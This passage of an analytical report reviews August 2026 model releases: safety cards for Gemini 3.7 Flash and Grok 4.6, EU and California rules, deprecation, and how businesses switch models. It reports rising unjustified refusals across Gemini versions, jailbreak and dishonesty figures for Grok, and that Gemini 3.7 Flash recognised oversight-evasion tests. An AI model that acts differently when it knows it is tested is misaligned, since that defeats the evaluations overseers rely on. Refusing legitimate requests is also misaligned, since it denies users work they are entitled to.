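| Unsafe answers to images (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unjustified refusals (lower is better) | +0.25 | +0.84 | +1.1 |
| Tone of refusals (higher is better) | −3.31 | −0.47 | +0.2 |

Google DeepMind considered Gemini 3.7 Flash about as safe as Gemini 3.6 Flash. Its staff checked the flagged answers by hand and found that nearly all were false alarms or minor problems.

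Google publishes the changes but not the underlying rates. An increase of 1.17 points could mean that unsafe answers rose from 1% to 2.17%, which would more than double them, or from 20% to 21.17%, which would matter much less.

Comparing each model only with the previous one can also hide a gradual change. Unjustified refusals, where the model declines a request it should have answered, increased in all three steps, by about 2.2 points in total. The total is approximate because Google revises the tests between versions.

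Specialists from outside the development team also tried to make Gemini 3.7 Flash misbehave, a practice called red teaming. They found its content safety similar to or better than that of Gemini 3.6 Flash, and the model met Google's launch requirements for child safety. The card has no figures for this work.

#### Capability levels and alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how the company decides whether a model needs extra protection before release. It uses three markers:

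- **Critical capability level:** the point at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.
- **Tracked capability level:** a lower point, where the harm could be significant but not severe. Google introduced these levels in April, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, and uses them only for weapons and for evading human oversight.
- **Alert threshold:** an early warning that a model may reach a critical level before Google next carries out a full assessment.

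A model that reaches an alert threshold can still go on sale. Google first examines how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response, usually adding safeguards. If Google decides the model is still far from that level, it can adjust the threshold instead.

Google can release even a model that reaches a critical level if it judges that the model's safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. It may consider, among other factors, whether competitors already offer similar models with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. A careless release by another company could therefore make it easier for Google to justify releasing its own model.

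Gemini 3.7 Flash reached two alert thresholds but no capability level.

| Area | Alert threshold | Capability level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Reached | Not reached |
| Cyberattacks | Reached | Not reached |
| Harmful manipulation | Not reached | Not reached |
| AI research | Not reached | Not reached |
| Evading human oversight | None set | Not reached |

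Of the results Google described, the weapons result came closest to the critical level. Some expert testers obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios. On average, the model gave testers a modest advantage over searching the web. Google still placed the model below the critical level because the average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it explicitly to get some of the details. The critical level concerns people with low to medium resources, who may not know enough to do that.

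Google also ruled out the lower, tracked level, saying the model lacked the depth to complete the most worrying plans. This is hard to reconcile with the experts' success, unless Google counts only what the model can provide without expert guidance. The card includes no scores that would settle the question.

The card reports its findings on cyberattacks in a single sentence. Earlier Gemini 3 models had also reached the alert threshold.

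In tests of evading oversight, Gemini 3.7 Flash was better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at working out details of its situation. It could tell when it was in a test, but it couldn't get around the restrictions. Its ability to recognise tests makes the behaviour tests a little less reliable, because a model might behave better when it knows it is being tested than in ordinary use.

#### When the full report appeared

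On 15 August, Google DeepMind was still promising to publish the full safety report "shortly". By 3 September, the card linked to it. Google released the next version, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 2 September, so outsiders had at most about 18 days to study the full report before then, and possibly none.

Google also added "agentic video understanding" to the model's description in the card during those weeks. The card has no list of revisions and gives only the month of publication, so readers would have had to compare the two versions to notice the change.

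### Grok 4.6

#### Whether the Grok models had cards

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, according to *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). A year later, *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026) reported that Grok 4.5 had no model card either, and the newsletter article *Model Drop* also reported none at launch.

Both were right about launch day, but SpaceXAI published a card soon after. The company released Grok 4.5 on 8 July and dated its first card 14 July. On 20 July it replaced that card with a version about five pages longer.

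Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (13 August 2026) called Grok 4.6 the second release in a row without a card. This was probably a mistake, since the Grok 4.6 card is dated 12 August and Forkast also seems to have missed the Grok 4.5 card, which had come out a month earlier. SpaceXAI may have posted the Grok 4.6 card slightly later than its date, but a first version must have existed by 17 August, when the company corrected it.

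#### Corrections and omissions

The corrections affected three safety tests and a benchmark called LAB, probably the one for legal work. The safety tests were HackerBench, which includes hacking requests the model should refuse, a self-harm test, and MASK, which tests honesty under pressure. SpaceXAI listed the four tests but not the old figures or the reasons for the changes, so the revised card doesn't show how large the errors were. The Grok 4.5 figures for the three safety tests match those in the July card, which suggests the errors were in the Grok 4.6 results.

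SpaceXAI's July card also contained a mistake, even after its revision. It listed the same scores for Grok 4.5 (38.4%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (40.7%) on DeepSearchQA, a search test, as on an unrelated test of database predictions. In the August card, their DeepSearchQA scores are 85.3% and 84.8%. Someone probably copied the wrong results into the July card.

SpaceXAI's August card also reports that Grok 4.6 came first on CursorBench 3.2, but it doesn't mention a problem with the earlier result for Grok 4.5, the model SpaceXAI built Grok 4.6 from. *Model Drop* reported that Cursor withdrew that result because a copy of Cursor's own code had accidentally entered the training data. Cursor may have replaced the affected tasks by August. If it hadn't, Grok 4.6's training data could have included some of the test material.

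The August card also omits a test of political and other bias that SpaceXAI ran on Grok 4.5. That model showed bias in 20.4% of cases, by far its worst behaviour result. The card therefore doesn't show whether Grok 4.6 improved.

#### Behaviour

Lower is better on all the tests in the table. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
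| Harmful requests answered | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Successful jailbreaks, SpaceXAI's standard set | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Harmful or dual-use hacking requests answered | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Failures on self-harm conversations | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Dishonest answers under pressure | 0.67% | 1.90% |

Grok 4.6 was better at refusing most harmful requests but did worse on the StrongREJECT, self-harm and honesty tests. SpaceXAI doesn't say how many prompts these tests used, which makes small changes hard to interpret. If each test had 1,000 prompts, self-harm failures would have risen from five to about eight, which could easily be chance. Dishonest answers would have risen from about seven to 19, which is harder to attribute to chance because the gap is about 2.4 times its standard error.

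SpaceXAI also compared Grok with competitors' models on the hacking test. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 35.7% of the requests and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 22.8%. But SpaceXAI wrote this test and used it to measure its own safeguards. Some of the requests could serve legitimate purposes, and other companies may allow them deliberately.

#### Dangerous abilities

SpaceXAI tested Grok 4.6's knowledge of biology and chemistry with the safeguards off. The model was slightly better than Grok 4.5 at solving problems in virology experiments and slightly worse on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. The company concluded that the model was below the thresholds in its own safety framework, but didn't give them in the card. With the safeguards on, Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous request in two internal sets, one on biology and one on chemistry.

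The model's ability to reproduce known software flaws barely changed. It improved more at attacking web applications, from 35.2% to 39.8%, and most at fixing security problems in code, from 49.4% to 58.7%. SpaceXAI also gave outside testers a version without restrictions and reported that the testers confirmed the company's hacking results. In its launch announcement, SpaceXAI called its pre-release testing its widest ever.

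Google treats a model's skill at AI research as a possible danger, because it could speed up AI development so much that society couldn't manage the risks. SpaceXAI tests similar skills but presents them as a benefit, and it sets no threshold at which it would add safeguards.

### Reusing an earlier assessment

Under its framework, Google must do the full assessment before releasing a new frontier model. A later version needs another only if it has meaningful new abilities or much better performance, and if Google also believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the model safe.

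Google gave Gemini 3.7 Flash its own assessment. But for Gemini 3.6 Flash, it relied on results from Gemini 3.1 Pro and ran extra hacking tests, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash, it relied on the results from Gemini 3.7 Flash.

There are good reasons not to repeat a full assessment of weapons risks for every new version of a model. These assessments need scarce experts, whose time may be better spent on models that have changed more. Much of a model's knowledge of biology comes from pretraining, so a new version with the same base model may contain little new knowledge that would help an attacker. Developers can check this assumption with quick tests, and Google runs some of them after post-training.

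The main objection is that post-training can greatly change what a model does with its knowledge. Gemini 3.7 Flash gained almost 17 points on long programming tasks in 23 days, and programming skill can also help with hacking. Safety behaviour can change just as quickly. According to OpenAI's safety document for its GPT-5.6 updates of 6 August, the May update to GPT-5.5 Instant improved its score for handling requests for sexual content from 0.836 to 0.989 and its score for gore from 0.604 to 0.797. An update could also make a model worse without any change to its name.

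Google partly answers this objection by repeating the automated behaviour tests for each new model. The tests showed that unsafe answers in several languages rose by 5.4 points in Gemini 3.8 Flash, almost as much as they had fallen in Gemini 3.6 Flash. A company that reused all of the previous model's results would have missed the increase.

Google's reuse of capability results for Gemini 3.8 Flash is harder to defend. Gemini 3.7 Flash had already reached two alert thresholds, so missing an improvement would matter more. Google said its assessments had found no meaningful new abilities in the relevant areas, but it didn't report extra hacking tests, as it had for Gemini 3.6 Flash, or new tests by weapons experts. Google also decides for itself whether an improvement is large enough to require a full assessment.

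### Why published weights raise the stakes

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can keep improving the safeguards after release. It can filter requests, ban abusive customers and fix weaknesses that testers find. SpaceXAI, for example, treats the jailbreaks that still work as cases to monitor and patch. ByteDance can do the same for Seed 2.1 Turbo, because it has not published the weights.

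These measures don't protect a model that someone has downloaded, because the user can run it without filters and retrain it to stop refusing. Google acknowledges in its framework that publishing weights may let people remove any of a model's safeguards. The developer also can't recall the copies if a tester later finds a serious problem.

The most important tests of an open-weight model are therefore those run with the safeguards off, and the developer needs the results before it publishes the weights. Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.AI and InclusionAI waited one to two weeks before publishing their weights, which gave them time to learn from customers' use. But a delay improves safety only if someone looks for problems, as Z.AI's security partners did, and the developer is willing to postpone publication.

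Moonshot published its technical report on Kimi K3 together with the weights, so outside researchers could not raise concerns about the report before people could download the model. Meta gave the downloadable Muse Spark 1.2 extra safety training, which protects people who use the model as Meta supplied it, but someone determined to misuse it could try to undo that training.

### What the law required

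#### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. It covers any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must then also test the model for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Next Web (2026) noted that the provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission, while Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash were released only three weeks apart. Google has not disclosed whether its Flash models cross the threshold.

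Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act, which they must follow whether or not they sign the code. Google signed it in July 2025, a week after Meta refused. In its training data summary, SpaceXAI answered "No" when asked whether it had signed the code with its copyright commitments.

#### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any later fine-tuning. The developer must publish a transparency report, which can be a model card, by the time it releases the model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Their transparency reports must summarise their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators.

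The duty to follow a published framework matters especially for SpaceXAI. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that the company broke its safety policy in 2025, soon after publishing it, when it released Grok Code Fast 1.

#### Which models the laws cover

Four of the models have a known number of active parameters, which is enough to estimate how much training data would take them over each threshold. Training takes about six calculations per active parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so each token takes about 624 billion calculations, and the model would reach 10²⁵ calculations after about 16 trillion tokens.

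| Model | Tokens needed for the EU threshold | Tokens needed for California's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 18 trillion | 175 trillion |
| GLM-5.3 | 42 trillion | 417 trillion |
| Ling 3.0 Flash | 327 trillion | 3,270 trillion |

Developers often train large models on 15 to 40 trillion tokens. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max are therefore probably above the EU threshold, GLM-5.3 could be on either side, and Ling 3.0 Flash is almost certainly below it. None of the four is likely to reach California's threshold. The estimate leaves out the calculations used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning, so the true totals are somewhat higher.

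Google, SpaceXAI, Meta and ByteDance have not published the figures needed to do the same for their models.

#### Whether an update triggers new duties

In the EU, a small update usually doesn't count as a new model. The Commission's guidelines treat further training by the same developer as part of the original model's lifecycle, so the developer has to update its existing documents rather than write new ones. SpaceXAI did this on the day it released Grok 4.6, publishing the model's training summary as the second version of Grok 4.5's.

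SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model but doesn't define the term. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.6 could qualify because they improved so much at programming, although their developers could argue that the base models were unchanged. A clearer problem is that SpaceXAI published the Grok 4.5 card six days after launch. If that model was above California's threshold, the card was too late, unless the company had already published the required information elsewhere.

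The United States also had a federal security review under an order of 2 June 2026, but developers could release models without submitting them.

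## How users chose among the models, and how soon they were replaced

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI all replaced their August language models within six weeks. Google stopped serving Gemini 3.7 Flash through its Gemini API 56 days after releasing it. Many developers moved to newer models about as quickly, but businesses that had built a model into their products had to run new tests, and often write new code, for each change.

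### How long each model stayed the newest

| Model | Release date | Successor | Days as the newest | Days for the version before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 2 September | 20 | 23 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | Muse Spark 1.3, 2 September | 28 | 27 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August | Grok 4.7, 21 September | 40 | 35 |

The Gemini dates come from Google's release notes (2026), and the Muse Spark 1.3 date comes from IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026). The Grok 4.7 date comes from a Fast Company article by Mark Sullivan, which the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat published in Arabic as *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (2026).

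Grok 4.7 came out later than Musk had promised. He first said it would take three to four weeks, as Newsquawk's *SpaceX (SPCX) CEO Musk says Grok 4.7 is significantly better than 4.6* also reported, which meant 9 September at the latest. On 2 September, according to The Standard, he promised the model in ten days, but it took 19.

Z.AI and Alibaba seem to have kept their version numbers for longer. In October, *AI Trung Quốc rơi vào “Khủng hoảng thừa”*, an article on the Vietnamese site Soha, still described GLM-5.3 Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash as recent releases. These are cheaper models with the same version numbers as GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 Max.

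Three weeks was also unusually short for Google. Gemini 3.5 Flash had been the newest Flash model for 63 days. Gemini 3.8 Flash lasted 71 days, until Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 12 November with instructions for switching from 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

### Replaced and withdrawn

A customer can usually keep using a model after its successor comes out. Google's *Gemini deprecations*, as it stood in June, describes two later steps. First comes deprecation, when Google announces that it no longer supports the model and will soon shut it down. Then comes shutdown, when Google turns the model off completely. Google promised to notify customers of the exact shutdown date.

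Google had announced no shutdown date for Gemini 3.7 Flash on the day it released the model (Tech Dev Notes, 2026). On 8 October, it announced the model's deprecation and began sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's release notes contain no earlier warning, though the company may have written to customers directly.

The table shows how long Google offered several of its finished language models through the Gemini API.

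| Model | Release date | Shut down or rerouted | Days available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 481 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 532 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 142 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 56 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 15 December 2026 (planned) | 63 |

A newer model can become unavailable before an older one. Google rerouted requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so 3.6 Flash stayed available after the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash no longer was.

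On Google's business platform, a request for a retired model typically returns an error, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions*. Rerouting instead keeps the customer's software running, but with a different model. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher than Gemini 3.7 Flash, but it also cost more per task and gave more unsafe answers in several languages. A company that ignored the October notice got all of these changes without changing its code.

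This limits what version pinning can do. Pinning means requesting an exact version, such as Gemini 3.7 Flash, instead of a general name that always leads to the newest one. Google offers both, and in May it pointed the general name for its latest Flash model to Gemini 3.5 Flash. A pinned name protects customers from such changes only until Google reroutes that name too.

Some customers can keep a model longer by using it through another service. Google's business platform has its own retirement dates, and Google extended one image model's date there from October 2026 to March 2027, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Only a copy of the weights gives lasting protection. A company that downloaded GLM-5.3 can run that same model for years, if it can afford the chips.

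### How quickly customers moved

The most detailed figures on switching come from Vercel, whose gateway connects developers' software to many companies' models. In its November report, covered in TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models*, use of a typical model peaked within four weeks of launch and had a half-life of about six weeks. According to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*, more than half of language model requests went to models less than two months old, up from less than three in ten.

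Vercel also found that three in four teams using a model at its peak had moved to another within a month. At that rate, the number of teams using a model would halve every two weeks, not every six. The difference may be because the heaviest users stay longest, or because teams that switch keep sending some requests to the old model. Of the teams that moved, four in five chose a newer model, and six in ten chose a model from a different developer.

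These customers are not typical. As Clubic points out, the gateway's purpose is to make switching easy. A bank that has spent months approving a model would probably switch much more slowly.

The investor Tunguz looked at the models that handled most of the traffic on OpenRouter in the week of 10 August. Weighted by use, they scored about 77% as high as the best model on the Intelligence Index and cost about a fortieth as much per token as Claude Fable 5. His figures leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and those customers may be more willing to pay for the best models.

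The share of companies' AI spending that went to the most advanced models also fell, from 53% at the start of August to 45% a month later, according to figures from the business-payments company Ramp in Big Technology's *What I Got Wrong About Meta’s Muse*. Landymore (2026), in *Nobody Wants Anthropic’s Best AI Model Anymore*, reported that spending on Anthropic's flagship was levelling off. Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026) concluded that Fable's extra sophistication made little difference for most corporate buyers.

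Ramp's chief economist said the competition came from other American models, not from Chinese or open-weight ones. In Vercel's September report, however, open-weight models handled 56% of all tokens, up from 13% in April. They accounted for only 14% of spending, according to TechRadar's *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed*. By those figures, the average token cost about eight times as much from a closed model as from an open-weight one, so open-weight models could take over much of the work and still barely appear in a study of spending.

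### What a change of model costs a business

Changing the model's name in a program takes a minute. The expensive part is finding out what else has changed.

In *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a customer on Google's developer forum wrote that their company's system made strict decisions based on a preview model's output, so even a small shift in the answers could put the whole system at risk. For example, a program might approve any claim that a model scores above 80. If a new model scores claims two points higher on average, the program will approve more of them, even if the replacement ranks the claims better.

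Prompts may need changing too. Google presented Gemini 3.6 Flash as a response to developers' complaints that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote too much. A company that had added firm instructions to be brief might have found the new model's answers too short with the same prompt.

Replacing a model sometimes breaks the software around it. When Google moved requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the new model did not accept the settings that control randomness, or requests in which the customer's software had written the start of the model's answer, so a harness that relied on either needed new code. In September, Google replaced a preview of its Antigravity agent with a version that used different names and formats for its file tools. It gave customers 18 days before shutting down the old version.

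A new version can also be worse at something that matters to the customer. Asked in January about GPT-5.2's writing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had "screwed that up", according to Futurism's *Sam Altman Says Oops*. OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning and coding. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants. He found that most of the feedback on it was negative. A benchmark average might not reveal either problem.

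The shorter a model's life, the harder it is to recover these costs. Suppose a company spends $10,000 in staff time to switch to a model that saves $0.50 per task. It has to run 20,000 tasks to break even. That is about 27 tasks a day if it can use the model for two years, but about 357 a day if the developer withdraws the model after 56 days.

Companies can skip versions, so SoftwareSeni's *The model release treadmill* is too strict in arguing that they have to finish assessing each model before the next one arrives. Shagun Ohri, who runs an AI infrastructure company, said in Mint's *Was this really a watershed week in the history of AI* that her team asks what has become materially better and whether it helps with their own work. Gartner, a research firm that advises technology buyers, urged companies in June to work on their data and processes instead of chasing the latest model, according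 to Computer Weekly's *Gartner warns AI model advantage is shrinking*. When a model is withdrawn, though, companies using it have to switch whether or not the new model is better.

### A small in-house test

A company can check a new model on its own work in a few days:

1. Collect about 100 tasks from real work, including some that went wrong in the past. Keep them fixed, so that later models face the same test.
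2. Write down what counts as a pass for each task before seeing any answers. For an invoice, it might be the right total, date and supplier.
3. Run the old model and the new one side by side, with the harness and effort setting the company would really use. Old results are no substitute, since the harness or the provider's service may have changed.
4. Run each task three times on each model, and count it as passed if at least two runs pass. This reduces the effect of luck.
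5. Record the cost and time of every run, including failures.
6. Compare the models task by task, and read the failures.

At the average costs Artificial Analysis measured, 300 runs would cost about $250 on Grok 4.6 and $460 on GPT-5.6 Sol. Writing the tasks and checking the answers will usually cost more than the runs.

Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the new model passes 12 that the old one fails and fails 5 that the old one passes. The two get the same result on the other 83. The new model scores seven points higher, which seems like a good reason to switch.

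The sign test measures how easily luck could produce that result. It uses only the 17 tasks on which the models differ, because the other 83 can't show which is better. If the models were equally good, each of the 17 would be like a coin toss, and the chance of 12 or more heads would be about 7%. Luck could just as easily have favored the old model, so the company should double that figure, which gives a p-value of about 0.14.

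Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven, which is too weak a result to justify a switch on quality alone. A split of 13 to 4 would bring the p-value just under 0.05, the usual threshold. Since one task can move the result across that threshold, it should not be treated as a sharp dividing line. A larger test is better, because with 200 tasks and the same proportions, a split of 24 to 10 would give a p-value of about 0.02. Rerunning the same 100 tasks is no substitute for adding new ones.

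The company can still decide on other grounds. If the new model costs half as much, a difference in its favour with a p-value of 0.14 is reassuring, because the company only needs to know that quality hasn't fallen much. But if one of the five new failures was an agent deleting a customer's records, the company might reject the model for that alone.

Testing every model this way quickly becomes impractical. IT之家 reported that Suresh Vasudevan, who runs the start-up Clockwork Systems, said his company might test only five models for a task even if it wanted to compare ten.

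### Services that choose a model for each request

A company can use a router, software that sends each request to one of several models, instead of choosing a single model. This is different from the router inside a mixture of experts. A simple router follows fixed rules, such as sending all translations to a cheap model. A more elaborate one uses a small model to estimate how difficult each request is.

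If a company's router sends 70% of tasks to Gemini 3.7 Flash at $0.40 per task and the other 30% to Claude Opus 5 at $2.03, the average cost per task is 0.7 × $0.40 + 0.3 × $2.03, or about $0.89. That is less than half the cost of using Opus 5 for everything.

A company can also try the cheap model first and pass the task on only if the answer fails a check. If 30% fail, the average cost is $0.40 + 0.3 × $2.03, or about $1.01. This costs more because the company pays twice for the hard tasks, but it doesn't have to guess in advance which ones they are. It works well for code with automatic tests and badly for work that is hard to check.

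Routers make it easier to add a new model, because the company can start by sending it 5% of requests. But switching models in the middle of a long task loses the caching discount, since one model can't use another's stored results. And when an answer is wrong, engineers have to work out whether the model or the router caused the error.

Big Technology considers routers one reason that spending moved to cheaper models, because they let companies see where a cheaper model is good enough.

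### The talk of "model fatigue"

In the first week of September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Tuesday, Meta and Google released their successors to the August models on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. CNBC's *‘Model fatigue’ sets in*, which IT之家 recounted at length, reported that executives and IT managers were spending a lot of time and money comparing products to avoid falling behind. Zhen Lu, who runs the AI company Runpod, called model fatigue a real problem, though he was also excited by the progress.

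Altman told CNBC that all the companies were speeding up, partly because everyone was back from their summer holidays. That may explain a busy week in September, but it can't explain the releases of 5 to 14 August, which came in the middle of the holidays.

Noah Faro, who leads technology at the financial AI start-up Farsight, said that apart from GPT-6 Astra, that week's releases were mostly updates to existing models. He thought Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 were the only recent releases that had really changed the industry. But Vasudevan argued that small updates add up to large changes that people notice only when they look back.

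Analysts told Soha that the fatigue was even stronger in China, where users increasingly responded only to major improvements in ability or large price cuts. Businesses there cared more about stable, predictable results, the cost of integration, data security and technical support. Demand for AI still kept growing. People can be tired of release announcements and still want the models, which may be why Vercel's customers kept switching.

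### Why developers release so often

Cheaper updates are the best-documented part of the explanation. Google and SpaceXAI could update their models in three to five weeks because they kept the same base model. This shows that developers could release often, but not why they chose to, since they could have saved several improvements for one larger release.

Competition for customers gives developers a reason to release improvements quickly. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026) linked the six-week gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to the fight for business customers. Vercel's figures support this. If use of a model peaks within four weeks and most teams that leave choose another developer, a company that holds back a finished improvement for three months could lose a lot of business. According to Sullivan, Arnal Dayaratna of the research firm IDC also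 pointed to pressure from open-source developers.

Developers respond to feedback, as Google did with Gemini 3.6 Flash. Feedback helps explain what goes into an update, but there is little evidence that it determines when the update is released.

The evidence that companies timed these releases around share offerings is weaker than the press coverage suggests. Gartner's Arun Chandrasekaran told Sullivan that AI companies time releases partly to shape investors' expectations, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. But neither company made any of the eleven models in WION's count. Google, Meta and Alibaba had been public for years, and SpaceXAI's parent had listed its shares in June, as SiliconANGLE reported.

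By Sullivan's count, Anthropic sped up from one flagship release every 46 days in the first half of the year to one every 26 days in the second half, up to late September, while OpenAI slowed from one every 46 days to one every 51. The time between completely new flagships hardly changed at either company, so much of Anthropic's acceleration came from cheaper or more specialised versions.

Companies probably choose exact release dates partly for publicity. Lu thought they had to keep attracting attention, and Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at the University of Notre Dame, told CNBC it was no coincidence that so many updates came in one week. Faro said a company might learn of a rival's plans from gossip or from how much cloud computing capacity is available. A commentary in TMTPost on 24 November described releases as a performance target in their own right. None of them offered documents or internal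 accounts, and releases are so frequent that some will fall in the same week by chance.

AI may also be speeding up model development. Anthropic estimated that by August its Claude models were leading 26% of its AI research and development, and OpenAI reported that its agents were working 3.1 days for every human working day. Dayaratna doubted that this was already driving the pace of releases and thought developers had instead learned what the market wanted.
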